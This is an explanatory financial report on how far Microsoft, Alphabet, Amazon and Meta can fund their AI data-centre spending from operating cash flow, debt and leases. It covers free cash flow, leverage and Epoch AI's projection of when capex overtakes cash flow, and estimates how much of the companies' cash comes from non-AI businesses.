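# How Long Big Tech Can Fund AI Spending from Cash Flow and Debt

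## What does it mean to pay for AI out of existing profits and debt?

Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon and Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) are the largest builders of data centres for AI. They are known as hyperscalers, companies that run data centres at the largest scale, for their own services or to rent out. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, puts the four companies' expected capital spending for 2026 at more than $720 billion by their own definitions, nearly three times their 2024 level. Sales of AI products cover only part of this spending. The rest comes from older businesses such as search advertising, online retail and office software, from lenders and landlords, and since 2026 from buyers of new shares.

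How long companies can keep paying for AI out of profits and debt depends on a few accounting quantities that press reports often confuse. The easiest way to distinguish them is to use an invented company with round numbers.

### A company that earns 100 and spends 130

Suppose a company runs a profitable advertising business. Each year its customers pay it 250. It pays 130 to staff, suppliers and power companies, and another 20 in tax and interest. The remaining 100 is its **operating cash flow**, the cash the business generates before any spending on buildings and equipment.

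In year one the company spends 130 on data centres that do not yet bring in revenue. This is **capital expenditure**, or capex, which means spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and servers. **Free cash flow** is operating cash flow minus cash capex, here 100 minus 130, or −30. Weaver's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* states that the term has no uniform definition, so two companies' figures may not be comparable. The company sells bonds for 30 to cover the shortfall, and its bank balance ends the year unchanged at 12.

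A cash flow statement lists the 100 under operating activities, the 130 under investing activities and the 30 under financing activities. The *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains these three headings for lay readers.

The company nevertheless reports a profit of 74, because accountants spread the 130 spent on infrastructure over the years the company uses it, a process known as depreciation, instead of charging it all in the year the company pays. The venture investor Tunguz writes that most hyperscalers depreciate AI infrastructure over five years. On that schedule, the first year's charge is 26. Subtracting this charge, 130 of running costs, and 20 of tax and interest from sales of 250 leaves 74.

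In year two the company does the same again.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 100 | 100 |
| Capital expenditure | 130 | 130 |
| Free cash flow | −30 | −30 |
| New borrowing | 30 | 30 |
| EBITDA | 120 | 120 |
| Tax and interest | 20 | 20 |
| Depreciation | 26 | 52 |
| Profit | 74 | 48 |
| Debt at year end | 30 | 60 |
| Cash at year end | 12 | 12 |
| Net debt | 18 | 48 |
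| Leverage (net debt ÷ EBITDA) | 0.15x | 0.40x |

(The example holds tax and interest at 20. In practice interest would rise with the debt and tax would probably fall with profit. It also assumes that the company has no older equipment left to depreciate.)

Free cash flow is the same in both years, but profit has dropped by a third because the company now records depreciation on two years' worth of data centres. If it keeps building at this pace and the data centres never earn anything, depreciation reaches 104 in year four and the company reports its first loss, of 4. In year five depreciation reaches 130 and the loss is 30, the same as the cash shortfall in every year so far. Healthy profits early in a building boom are therefore weak evidence that the boom is paying for itself.

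Alphabet was in the same position as the invented company in the second quarter of 2026, with an operating margin of 34% and free cash flow of −$5.9 billion, according to *大厂AI竞赛，从技术周期走进资本周期* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. The investment site Advisor Perspectives points out that negative free cash flow is often normal for a company investing heavily in growth, but the company still has to cover the shortfall. FINRA, the US brokerage regulator, notes in *Using Financial Statements to Evaluate Investment Opportunities* that even a profitable company can run into trouble if it does not generate enough cash to pay its bills.

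Profit can also fall without any cash being spent. After year two, the invented company's books value its data centres at 182, which is the 260 it paid less 78 of depreciation. If they turned out to be worthless, the company would have to write off all 182 and report a large loss, but the write-off would use no cash that year. Hong (2026) reports in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* that the research firm Gartner expects more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending worldwide could be exposed to such write-downs by the end of 2030. A write-down on that scale would hurt shareholders, and whether it stopped construction would depend on how lenders responded.

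### What lenders look at

Lenders compare a company's debt with its yearly earnings. They usually measure earnings as **EBITDA**, which is earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (the equivalent of depreciation for assets such as patents). The invented company's EBITDA is 250 minus 130, or 120. **Net debt** is debt minus cash, and **leverage** is debt, after any adjustments the lender makes, divided by EBITDA. After two years of borrowing, the company has low leverage of 48 divided by 120, which analysts write as 0.4x.

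EBITDA leaves out depreciation, so it stays at 120 while profit falls from 74 to 48. This omission may be harmless for an owner of office buildings, but a company that must replace its chips every five years has a recurring cost that EBITDA excludes. A ratio based on EBITDA therefore makes that company's debts look easier to carry than they are.

Companies can also take on debt through leases. Suppose that on the last day of year two, the company adds another data centre through a **finance lease**, which accountants treat as a purchase on credit. The building is worth 24, and the company pays almost nothing at signing, so free cash flow for the year is still −30. But the company now owes another 24, and a careful lender adds it to the 48, which raises leverage to 0.6x. The research group Epoch AI excludes finance leases when it compares the hyperscalers' capex with their operating cash flow,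 because little cash moves when the lease begins. Someone measuring how much computing capacity the companies are adding would want to include them, so a capex total is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts finance leases.

A change in an asset's estimated life can change how its lease is classified. Accountants class a lease as a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's useful life. Shorter leases may count as operating leases, depending on other tests, and accountants treat those much like ordinary rent. In 2026 Microsoft lengthened its estimate of a data centre's life from 15 years to 25. A 15-year lease covers all of the shorter life but only 60% of the longer one, so many of Microsoft's finance leases became operating leases. *AI“资本局”* (董, 2026) summarises a research note in which Morgan Stanley analysts observe that the change makes Microsoft's capex look lower and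 its free cash flow look higher without changing its obligations.

Rating agencies such as S&P and Moody's try to adjust for such differences by adding lease liabilities and some guarantees to a company's debt. A **credit rating** is a letter grade, from AAA downwards, that gives an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay in full and on time. Leverage is one of the main inputs, and agencies often publish the level above which they may lower a company's grade. This threshold differs between companies. If it is 1.0x for the invented company, which has EBITDA of 120 and adjusted debt of 72, the company has **headroom** to borrow another 48 before reaching it. If the company borrowed nothing more, its EBITDA could instead fall to 72 before leverage reached the threshold.

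### The revenue gap, and a reply to it

Sceptics of the AI building boom estimate how much customers must eventually pay to give data-centre owners a return, and find that AI sales fall well short. *AI’s $1.5T Question* (dcahn, 2026), by the investor David Cahn, takes roughly $750 billion of hyperscaler data-centre capex in 2026 and doubles it to allow for a 50% margin. End customers must therefore pay $1.5 trillion over the lifetime of that one year's investment. *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031* (Dina, 2026) reports an estimate by the consultancy Bain, which starts from industry-wide spending of $1.5 trillion a year by 2031 and assumes that capex is about 25% of revenue. The industry would then need about $6 trillion a year, against $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion from existing AI products. Gartner estimates that data-centre owners need $8.5 trillion in total through 2030 to cover capital and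 financing costs and earn a 12% return, but can expect at most $3.6 trillion.

The three figures measure different things, and each depends on an assumption. Cahn's $1.5 trillion is a lifetime sum. If the equipment lasts five years, it comes to $300 billion a year, though five successive years of building at the same pace would raise the requirement to $1.5 trillion a year. Tunguz calculates that $431 billion of AI capex needs $180 billion of annual revenue if the chips last five years, and $276 billion if they last three. Bain's $6 trillion assumes that companies spend 25% of their revenue on capex. Morgan Stanley's analysts find that the hyperscalers now spend more than 40% of theirs on AI capex, and at 40% Bain's figure would fall to $3.75 trillion. That is still about twice the most Bain expects existing products to earn. The size of the gap is very uncertain, but reasonable changes to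 the assumptions do not close it.

Missing the required revenue would make the data centres a poor investment, but a company could keep building them as long as it had other money to pay for them. Semafor argued in September 2025 that companies with large older businesses can cover the shortfall for years. It contrasted the railway and telecoms builders, which borrowed heavily, with technology giants that were spending profits from advertising, software and cloud computing. Gartner accepts a version of this argument. It expects the diversified businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet to help sustain their investment, while neoclouds, smaller firms that specialise in renting out AI computing, must earn returns soon to keep operating.

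The argument that big tech can pay for AI out of existing profits has had to change since 2025. In October of that year, an analyst quoted in Fortune (2025) said the hyperscalers had paid for capex mostly from internal cash flow, not by issuing debt or shares. J.P. Morgan Asset Management concluded that the buildout looked more resilient to tightening credit than earlier booms. By the second quarter of 2026, however, the combined capex of the four hyperscalers and Oracle had passed their combined operating cash flow, according to Advisor Perspectives, and the five had issued nearly $200 billion of debt in six months, compared with $136 billion in all of 2025. One can still argue that the older businesses pay for most of the spending and support enough borrowing to cover the rest. That is a serious argument, but relying on debt removes much of the protection from credit markets that made the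 original version attractive.

The word "older" also needs a careful definition, because Semafor counted cloud computing among the established businesses, yet a growing part of cloud revenue comes from renting out AI computing. **Legacy cash flow** here means the operating cash flow that would exist without any sales of AI products or AI computing, which is smaller and less certain than total operating cash flow.

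### Three ceilings

When commentators write that the companies are approaching the limit of what they can spend, they may have any of three amounts in mind.

The lowest ceiling is the **cash-flow ceiling**, which limits spending to current operating cash flow. For the invented company it is 100 a year, and the company crossed it the first day it needed a loan. This ceiling is easy to measure from company filings, and crossing it is a real change in how a company funds itself. But a company can keep spending past it, and Epoch AI lists running down cash, borrowing and issuing new shares as ways to do so. A company can also free up cash without raising more by ending share buybacks. The hyperscalers have largely done this already. Advisor Perspectives puts the five companies' buybacks at $5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, down from a peak of $50 billion in the last quarter of 2021, so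 there is little left to cut.

The **rating ceiling** is the most a company can spend while keeping its present credit rating. With headroom of 48 and a shortfall of 30 a year, the invented company would reach 1.0x in 1.6 years, a period called its **runway**. The runway is very sensitive to the older business's earnings. Suppose EBITDA rises by 20% in year three, to 144, and stays there. The company can then carry more debt, and its shortfall shrinks to 6 a year, so the runway lengthens to twelve years. If capex also rises by 20%, to 156, the runway is only two and a quarter years. If EBITDA instead falls by 20% while capex stays at 130, the runway is about five months. Disagreement over how long the real companies can keep spending is mostly about how fast EBITDA and capex will grow, and much less about the size of their current debts.

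A company may also decide that its rating is not worth protecting. The outer limit is then the **investor ceiling**, the most that buyers of bonds and shares would fund at any price. No ratio gives its value, because it depends partly on the borrower and partly on other borrowers. The bond manager PIMCO considers both, asking whether AI companies' balance sheets will weaken and whether their growing share of bond indexes will strain the wider market. A company well inside its rating ceiling might find that investors already hold as much AI debt as they want, while one that has borrowed more than is comfortable might still raise money at a higher cost. For example, Oracle's capex already exceeds its operating cash flow on Epoch AI's trend lines, and its ten-year bonds yield about 6.9%, by Morgan Stanley's figures.

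The cost of borrowing limits spending well before the money runs out. If the invented company let its debt grow to 300, it would pay 15 a year in interest at 5%, or 30 a year at 10%, which is as much as its original shortfall. The commentary on 虎嗅网 argues that the cost of capital already sets the upper limit on growth in computing power, because a company with cheaper capital can wait longer for its data centres to fill and can survive a price war. That is probably too strong for companies whose older businesses still pay for most of what they build, but it fits a company that borrows most of what it spends.

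Rising debt also changes what investors are betting on. If the invented company stopped building after year two, its advertising business could repay its debt of 72 in under nine months, so lenders hardly need to judge whether AI will make money. With a debt of 600, repayment would take six years even before the extra interest, so lenders would have to believe that the data centres will eventually earn some money.

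## How much cash do the four companies generate, and how much do they spend?

Between July and September 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more cash on buildings and equipment than their operations generated, while Microsoft had cash left over. Together, the four companies had a shortfall of about $26 billion, compared with a surplus of about $62 billion a year earlier.

The table gives the quarter's figures in billions of dollars. The companies define capex differently, so each entry states what it includes.

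| | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow | Free cash flow, year to September | Capex plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | at most 45 | 78.7, with finance leases | −33.5 | −42.4 | about 220, cash only |
| Alphabet | 42.3 | 51.4, cash only | −9.1 | 19.7 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 32.8 | 34.9, with repayments on finance leases | −2.1 | 85.0 together with Microsoft | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | at most 64 | 45.2, with new finance leases | 18.6 | 85.0 together with Meta | 170 |
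| All four | at most 184 | 210.2, mixed definitions | −26.1 | 62.4 | 720–740 |

*Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) gives Alphabet's cash flow figures from its results release. *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (Xinhua, 2026) gives Meta's capex and free cash flow. Amazon (2026) reports its own cash flow for the last twelve months. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), published in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, gives quarterly free cash flow for all four companies. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of the four companies' spending, gives the capex plans and the combined twelve-month total.

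The operating cash flow figures for Amazon and Microsoft are upper limits, because they are calculated by adding all capex to free cash flow, which assumes the companies paid for all of it in cash. Microsoft's actual figure could be a little higher, though, if it paid during the quarter for equipment that had arrived earlier.

Subtraction confirms Alphabet's free cash flow (42.3 − 51.4 = −9.1, in billions of dollars) and Meta's (32.8 − 34.9 = −2.1). Amazon's and Microsoft's need an indirect check. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' combined free cash flow at $62.4 billion for the year to September, down from $150.6 billion for the year to June. The later total adds the newest quarter and drops the same quarter a year earlier, so if the newest quarter was −$26.1 billion, the third quarter of 2025 must have been about $62 billion. Alphabet generated $24.5 billion of that and Meta $10.6 billion,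 while OpenCapital's *Microsoft Cash Flow Statement* gives $25.7 billion for Microsoft. That leaves a little over $1 billion for Amazon, which is plausible because its free cash flow over that whole year was $14.8 billion.

The companies also define free cash flow slightly differently. Amazon subtracts proceeds from equipment sales and incentives from its purchases before deducting them from cash flow. Meta deducts principal repayments on finance leases as well as purchases. The combined figures are therefore approximate, but the differences are small compared with the swing of $88 billion.

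### Why the four results differ

Amazon has the largest shortfall because it spends the most on property and equipment. Its operations brought in $168.3 billion in the year to September, 29% more than the year before. That is close to Alphabet's roughly $179.5 billion over the same period and Microsoft's $170.1 billion in the year to March 2026. But Amazon's purchases of property and equipment, net of proceeds from sales and incentives, rose from $115.9 billion to $210.7 billion, so it had to cover a $42.4 billion gap from reserves or outside money.

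Amazon attributes the increase mainly to AI, though its capex covers much else. The $220 billion it plans to spend in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025, includes robots and satellites, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Amazon Web Services, the cloud division, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion of capex in the third quarter. The other $27.6 billion is nearly as large as the company's entire cash shortfall, so attributing the whole shortfall to AI would be an overstatement.

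The timing of Prime Day probably also made Amazon's third quarter look worse. Amazon held the sale entirely in the third quarter in 2025, but moved it to the second quarter in most large countries in 2026, so some of the cash that would normally have arrived between July and September had already come in.

Alphabet spent 114% more on property and equipment than a year earlier, and its operations brought in 13% less cash even though operating income rose 30%. Operating cash flow fell mainly because of working capital, which includes unsold goods and bills that customers have yet to pay. Rijo calculates that working capital absorbed $17.4 billion in the quarter, whereas it released $3.8 billion a year earlier.

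Some of this money went into chips. Alphabet now sells complete systems built around its own AI processors (TPUs), and it has to pay for the hardware before customers pay for the systems. Its inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September, and the third quarter's increase alone used $3.2 billion of cash. Alphabet also paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine, according to 王. Without the fine and the inventory increase, its free cash flow would have been about −$0.6 billion, close to break-even. The fine is a one-off, but inventory will probably keep using cash as long as chip sales grow.

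Meta had the mildest of the three shortfalls. Its capex rose 80%, while its operating cash flow rose only about 9%, based on published figures, from roughly $30 billion to $32.8 billion. Meta also recorded a $9.9 billion charge for a legal settlement over teenagers' mental health. The full charge reduced operating profit, but only the amount Meta paid before the end of September reduced operating cash flow.

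Microsoft has a surplus partly because it acquires some of its data centres through finance leases. Its reported capex includes new finance leases, but its free cash flow excludes both the leases and the later repayments of principal, which count as financing. For the last quarter of 2025, *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure*, a Reuters analysis by Murugaboopathy and Dogra, reports operating cash flow of $35.8 billion and capex of $37.5 billion, including finance leases. Microsoft's free cash flow was $5.9 billion, rather than the $1.7 billion shortfall those figures imply, because it paid only about $29.9 billion in cash.

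In the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft's cash payments for property and equipment grew faster than its total capex, which rose 30%, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). The company attributed this to the timing of payments and a smaller share of finance leases. Short-lived assets such as chips made up about 75% of its capex, whereas a year earlier they made up half.

The larger reason for Microsoft's surplus is that it spends less. Its operating cash flow was almost the same as Amazon's, but it paid $97.2 billion for property and equipment in the year to March 2026, less than half of what Amazon paid in the year to September. In the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft paid out $10.2 billion in dividends and share repurchases, according to its *FY27 Q1* results release, which left $8.4 billion of its free cash flow.

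### How much to read into one negative quarter

Negative free cash flow in a single quarter is a poor indicator of the underlying business's health. Amazon's free cash flow was −$33.5 billion in the same quarter that it reported the highest operating margin in its history.

One quarter's free cash flow does not establish a trend. Microsoft's fell from $25.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $5.9 billion in the fourth, then recovered to $15.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Quarterly figures swing because companies pay for equipment in large, irregular amounts and because retail sales and advertising are seasonal. Twelve-month totals smooth out most of these swings, and by that measure only Amazon's free cash flow is clearly negative. Even so, nearly four fifths of Amazon's outflow for the year came in the latest quarter.

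Alphabet's free cash flow was also negative in the second quarter, and over the first nine months of 2026 it spent $4.8 billion more on property and equipment than its operations brought in. Its spending plan for the year leaves $63 billion to $73 billion to spend in the fourth quarter. Its operations brought in about $52.4 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025. If operating cash flow grows by 13%, the rate for the year so far, free cash flow will be between −$4 billion and −$14 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026 and negative for the full year.

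Meta plans an even sharper increase in spending. It spent $85.8 billion in the first nine months, so its plan implies $49 billion to $59 billion in the fourth quarter, up from $34.9 billion in the third. The company expects revenue to rise by 13% to 18% between the two quarters. If operating cash flow rises at the same rate, the small shortfall of the third quarter will grow to between $11 billion and $22 billion, though Meta could spend less than planned.

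王 reports that S&P projects negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027 for a group of six companies, the four plus Oracle and SpaceX, and expects no recovery until about 2029.

### Epoch AI's estimate of when capex overtakes cash flow

Epoch AI tried to predict when the companies would run out of free cash flow. It took quarterly figures for the four companies and Oracle from their machine-readable SEC filings. For each quarter, it added up the five companies' operating cash flow and, separately, their cash payments for property and equipment. It left out new finance leases. Oracle's fiscal quarters do not match the calendar, so Epoch AI assigned each one to the calendar quarter it overlaps most.

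Epoch AI then fitted an exponential curve to each series from the second quarter of 2023, just after the release of GPT-4, to the first quarter of 2026. An exponential curve assumes a constant percentage growth rate, so Epoch AI used ordinary least squares to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the twelve quarterly values, minimising the sum of the squared distances between the line and the points. Capex was growing at about 70% a year and operating cash flow at about 23%. Extended forward, the curves crossed around the third quarter of 2026, when the five companies' combined free cash flow would be zero.

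Small errors in the fitted curves can noticeably shift the crossing date. With capex growing at 70% a year and operating cash flow at 23%, the ratio of capex to cash flow rises by a factor of 1.70 ÷ 1.23, or about 1.38, each year, which is roughly 8% a quarter. On the fitted curves, capex was therefore about 85% of operating cash flow at the start of 2026, two quarters before the crossing. An error of 8% in either curve would move the crossing by a quarter, and quarterly cash flows often vary by more than that.

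Epoch AI's own sensitivity tests shifted the crossing by similar amounts. When it started the fit for operating cash flow in different quarters from the first of 2022 to the second of 2023, the crossing ranged from the second to the fourth quarter of 2026. Adjusting for seasonal patterns, such as the large amounts of cash Amazon collects at the end of each year, delayed the crossing by about a quarter.

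Epoch AI presents these curves as extrapolations, not as a considered forecast. They do not account for whether the new data centres will earn enough to make operating cash flow grow faster. They also become implausible if extended far. At the same growth rates, capex would be 138% of operating cash flow one year after the curves cross and about 190% after two.

### How the dates have held up

The combined result fits Epoch AI's estimate, which puts the central date for capital spending to overtake operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, the four companies without Oracle had a shortfall of $26.1 billion on operating cash flow of at most $184 billion, so their capital spending was at least 14% higher than their cash flow. At the pace of the fitted curves, spending would take about five months to go from equaling cash flow to exceeding it by that much.

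The dates for individual companies were less accurate.

| | Epoch AI's crossing date | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | already past | capex was 174% of operating cash flow in the year to May 2026 |
| Amazon | around the time of the analysis, in 2026 | twelve-month free cash flow was $1.2 billion in March and −$42.4 billion in September |
| Alphabet | first quarter of 2027 | negative since the second quarter of 2026 |
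| Meta | third quarter of 2027 | negative in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Microsoft | third quarter of 2028 | still positive |

Capex has caught up with operating cash flow at Oracle and Amazon, as the curves implied. According to Murugaboopathy and Dogra, Oracle spent $55.7 billion on capex in its last financial year and had operating cash flow of $32 billion. Amazon's free cash flow was almost exactly zero over the twelve months to the end of March, the last date in Epoch AI's data.

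Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative three quarters before the date Epoch AI projected, and Meta's a full year before. The comparison is a little unfair to Epoch AI, because quarterly figures scatter around a smooth curve, and a company whose free cash flow is heading towards zero will usually have a negative quarter before the curves cross. Meta also subtracts lease repayments when it calculates free cash flow, while Epoch AI subtracts only purchases. If those repayments came to more than $2.1 billion in the quarter, Meta's free cash flow was still positive on Epoch AI's measure.

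I would not rely much on that for Alphabet, whose free cash flow is already negative for the first nine months of the year.

Weaker operating cash flow and higher capex both contributed to the company's deficit. If its operating cash flow had grown since the third quarter of 2025 at the five-company trend of 23%, it would have had a surplus of about $8 billion in the latest quarter, despite the record capex. It would also have had a surplus, of about $1.6 billion, if capex had grown by 70% instead of 114%, despite the fine and the inventory.

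Capex growth has also sped up across the group. Fitzgerald finds that the four companies' capex, using their own differing definitions, was 84% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. If growth speeds up, a curve fitted to the years when spending grew by 70% will give too late a date for spending to overtake cash flow.

Microsoft's crossing date is too far off to test. Its third-quarter free cash flow was 28% lower than a year earlier. If it keeps shifting from leasing equipment to buying it outright, more of its capex will count against free cash flow, and the crossing would come sooner.

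### What the companies plan to spend next

In January 2026, the four companies planned to spend at least $640 billion that year, including an estimate for Microsoft. By October, the total was $720 billion to $740 billion. Microsoft had cut its figure from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, and Meta had raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion.

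These plans seem low given what the companies have already spent. Fitzgerald counts more than $515 billion in the first nine months. Together with Alphabet's and Meta's large fourth-quarter plans, that leaves roughly $93 billion for Amazon and Microsoft combined in the fourth quarter, compared with $124 billion in the third. Part of the gap exists because Amazon's plan covers only cash, while the running total includes its finance leases. Amazon may also overshoot its plan.

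None of the published plans includes a spending figure for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion for the four companies is likely, and 王 cites an industry expectation of $1.3 trillion. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company can fund its plan.

In July 2026, analysts expected the four companies and Oracle to generate about $340 billion more in annual operating cash flow in 2027 than in 2025, and to spend $534 billion more on capex, according to Murugaboopathy and Dogra. Their annual free cash flow would then fall by $194 billion over two years. The four companies' free cash flow has already fallen by $147 billion in one year, from $209.1 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62.4 billion in the year to September 2026. Analysts have also been slow to catch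 up with the spending. Between January and July 2026, they raised their estimate of the five companies' 2026 capex from about $485 billion to $730 billion. If the four companies do spend $1 trillion in 2027, their operating cash flow will have to grow by around $270 billion that year just to stop the shortfall from widening.

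## How much of that cash comes from businesses other than AI?

Businesses other than AI probably still generate about three quarters to nine tenths of the four companies' operating cash flow, or roughly $500 billion to $610 billion a year. The range is wide because none of the companies reports this cash flow separately, so outsiders have to estimate it from partial disclosures.

The estimate subtracts the cash margin on AI sales from operating cash flow. That margin is what customers pay for AI computing and AI subscriptions minus the cost of the electricity, rent and staff needed to supply them. The costs exclude chip depreciation, which uses no cash. The estimate separately subtracts prepayments by AI customers, because they raise operating cash flow before the company has supplied anything. AI customers' unpaid bills need no subtraction because that money is not yet in operating cash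 flow.

The estimate still subtracts the cost of AI research. A company that gave up on AI could also stop training models and lay off researchers, which would raise its cash flow above the estimate.

### Cloud growth and backlogs

Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet make most of their AI sales through their cloud divisions, which are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Azure and Google Cloud. The table gives figures for the third quarter of 2026 in billions of dollars.

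| | Revenue | Growth in a year | Operating income | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 46.0 | 39% | 17.8 | 578 |
| Azure | 33.2 | 48% | not reported separately | 677, all Microsoft commercial contracts |
| Google Cloud | 30.7 | 103% | 11.1 | 568, all of Alphabet |

Growth is accelerating at all three cloud businesses. AWS had its fastest growth in nearly five years, and its operating income rose 55%, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Azure had grown 43% in the previous quarter, according to 王. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) reported 82% growth for Google Cloud. The three businesses' combined revenue was about $110 billion in the third quarter, up 56% from about $71 billion a year earlier.

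Only part of this revenue comes from AI, and it is hard to separate from the rest. Andy Jassy told investors that companies move their data to AWS, run AI on it, and use more ordinary computing and storage as a result, according to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻's account of the call. Those ordinary services would count as legacy business, though some of their growth depends on AI.

A backlog is the value of signed contracts for services a company has yet to supply. The three backlogs total about $1.8 trillion, but they cover different things. Microsoft's includes office software. Alphabet's includes $16.8 billion from Crux AI, a jointly owned company where Google is a minority shareholder, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) put its cloud backlog at just over $460 billion in the spring, nearly double the figure a quarter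 earlier.

These contracts will not pay for much of the current construction. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) said it expected to turn about 30% of its backlog, or roughly $200 billion, into revenue within twelve months. Customers mostly pay as they use a service, so a cloud company usually has to build the data centre before it gets paid. Lenders may see a large backlog as evidence that the money will come, but it also commits the company to more capex.

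### A worked estimate for Microsoft

Microsoft is the easiest of the four to estimate because it discloses how much revenue it receives from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. This was $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, including OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments. Prior (2026) points out in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* that the company does not disclose its margin on these sales.

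Operating cash flow for the same year was about $183 billion. This is the $170.1 billion for the year to March, plus $55.4 billion for the June quarter, minus $42.6 billion for the June quarter a year earlier.

OpenAI supplies most of Microsoft's AI revenue. Corden (2026) reports an analysis that puts its share at around 70%, which would make the total about $34 billion. This is reasonably consistent with Microsoft's own statement that nearly 90% of its $214 billion of cloud revenue came from customers other than frontier model companies, which develop the most advanced AI models. That leaves a little over $21 billion from frontier model companies.

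Microsoft had not collected all of this money, because OpenAI still owed it $6.0 billion at the end of June. If OpenAI had owed nothing a year earlier, the cash from AI sales was closer to $28 billion. The unpaid bills also suggest that OpenAI, Microsoft's largest AI customer, pays after using the service, so the estimate includes no deduction for prepayments.

The cash margin is the weakest input. Microsoft's cloud business had a gross margin of 65% in the June quarter, after depreciation, so its cash margin was higher. But that business includes office software, and Microsoft says a shift in sales towards Azure is lowering the gross margin, so renting out AI chips is probably less profitable than the average. Assumed cash margins of 40% and 80% should cover most of the plausible range.

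| Microsoft, year to June 2026, $ billion | AI contributes little | AI contributes a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 183 | 183 |
| Cash from AI sales | 28 | 34 |
| Assumed cash margin | 40% | 80% |
| AI's contribution | 11 | 27 |
| Legacy cash flow | 172 | 156 |

Legacy businesses therefore generated 85% to 94% of Microsoft's operating cash flow. Microsoft's free cash flow for the year was about $67 billion, which implies cash capex of about $116 billion, and it returned $43 billion to shareholders through dividends and buybacks. Without any AI sales, it would have been between $3 billion short and $13 billion ahead after paying for both, so its legacy businesses could have covered nearly all of that spending.

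Subtracting only the margin assumes that the costs of AI disappear along with the customers. If Microsoft lost all its AI customers but kept the data centres staffed and powered in the hope of winning them back, its cash flow would fall by the full $34 billion of AI revenue, to about $149 billion.

AI's share is also growing quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft earned $10 billion from OpenAI, about 11% of its revenue. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that this was more than Microsoft earned from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and Surface devices. OpenAI's unpaid bills rose to $7.2 billion, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), so Microsoft collected about $8.8 billion of the $10 billion. If OpenAI still makes up 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue, that revenue was about $14 billion for the quarter. With the same margins,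 legacy businesses supplied 82% to 92% of operating cash flow.

### An estimate for all four companies

The group's AI revenue has to be estimated from its cloud revenue. The three cloud divisions' quarterly revenue rose by $39 billion in a year, an increase equal to 36% of their current revenue. Some of that increase was ordinary growth unrelated to AI, but it also leaves out the AI computing they were already selling a year earlier. A reasonable guess is that AI makes up between a third and a half of current cloud revenue, or $37 billion to $55 billion a quarter. Microsoft's $14 billion in AI revenue would be 43% of Azure's revenue, though some of it comes from subscriptions and revenue sharing outside Azure.

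If AI's cash margins were 40% to 80%, it contributed $15 billion to $44 billion of the group's third-quarter operating cash flow, which was at most $184 billion. Legacy businesses supplied the other 76% to 92%. The four companies generated about $660 billion over the latest year, using Microsoft's year to June and four times Meta's third-quarter figure. At the same shares, legacy businesses supplied $500 billion to $610 billion of that total.

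The companies plan capex of $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026. Legacy cash flow would cover 68% to 85% of that, before dividends. The comparison is approximate because the plans mix cash spending with finance leases.

AI subscriptions add some uncertainty, though less than the cloud margin does. Microsoft has sold more than 30 million seats of its Copilot assistant, but it also sells Copilot inside larger office packages. Alphabet reports 350 million paid subscriptions without separating its AI plans from YouTube and storage. Customers who bought either company's bundles might have bought the older product anyway.

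### Why advertising does not fit on either side

The estimate counts all advertising as legacy business. Advertisers pay Google and Meta for customers' attention and would keep paying even if nobody bought AI computing. But both companies use AI to choose and place advertisements, so some of this cash is a return on AI spending. 王 writes that Meta's return on AI comes mainly from more effective advertising, since the company sells little computing to others.

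Google's figures show how hard it is to separate AI's contribution from the rest of the business. Paid clicks on its own sites rose 8% in the third quarter and the average price per click rose 4%, according to Rijo. Together these imply growth of about 12%, matching the growth in search revenue. People may have searched more because of Google's AI answers, better targeting may have made each click worth more, or advertisers may have had larger budgets.

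Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, credits AI with the fastest growth in search queries in five years (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). Yet search revenue grew more slowly than in the second quarter, when it rose 17%, so more queries do not translate directly into more cash.

The classification matters most for Meta. Its third-quarter revenue rose by about $13 billion from a year earlier, to $64.6 billion. If AI caused half of that increase and Meta kept 80% of that half as cash, counting it as AI cash flow would reduce legacy cash flow by about $5 billion a quarter, or 16% of Meta's operating cash flow.

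Even that calculation assumes that advertising would have continued as before without AI. Google might have lost searches to chatbots if it had not built its own. If so, part of its AI spending protects its existing business. Advertising cash is therefore a fairly safe source of funds if AI products sell badly, but less safe if the company stops investing in AI altogether.

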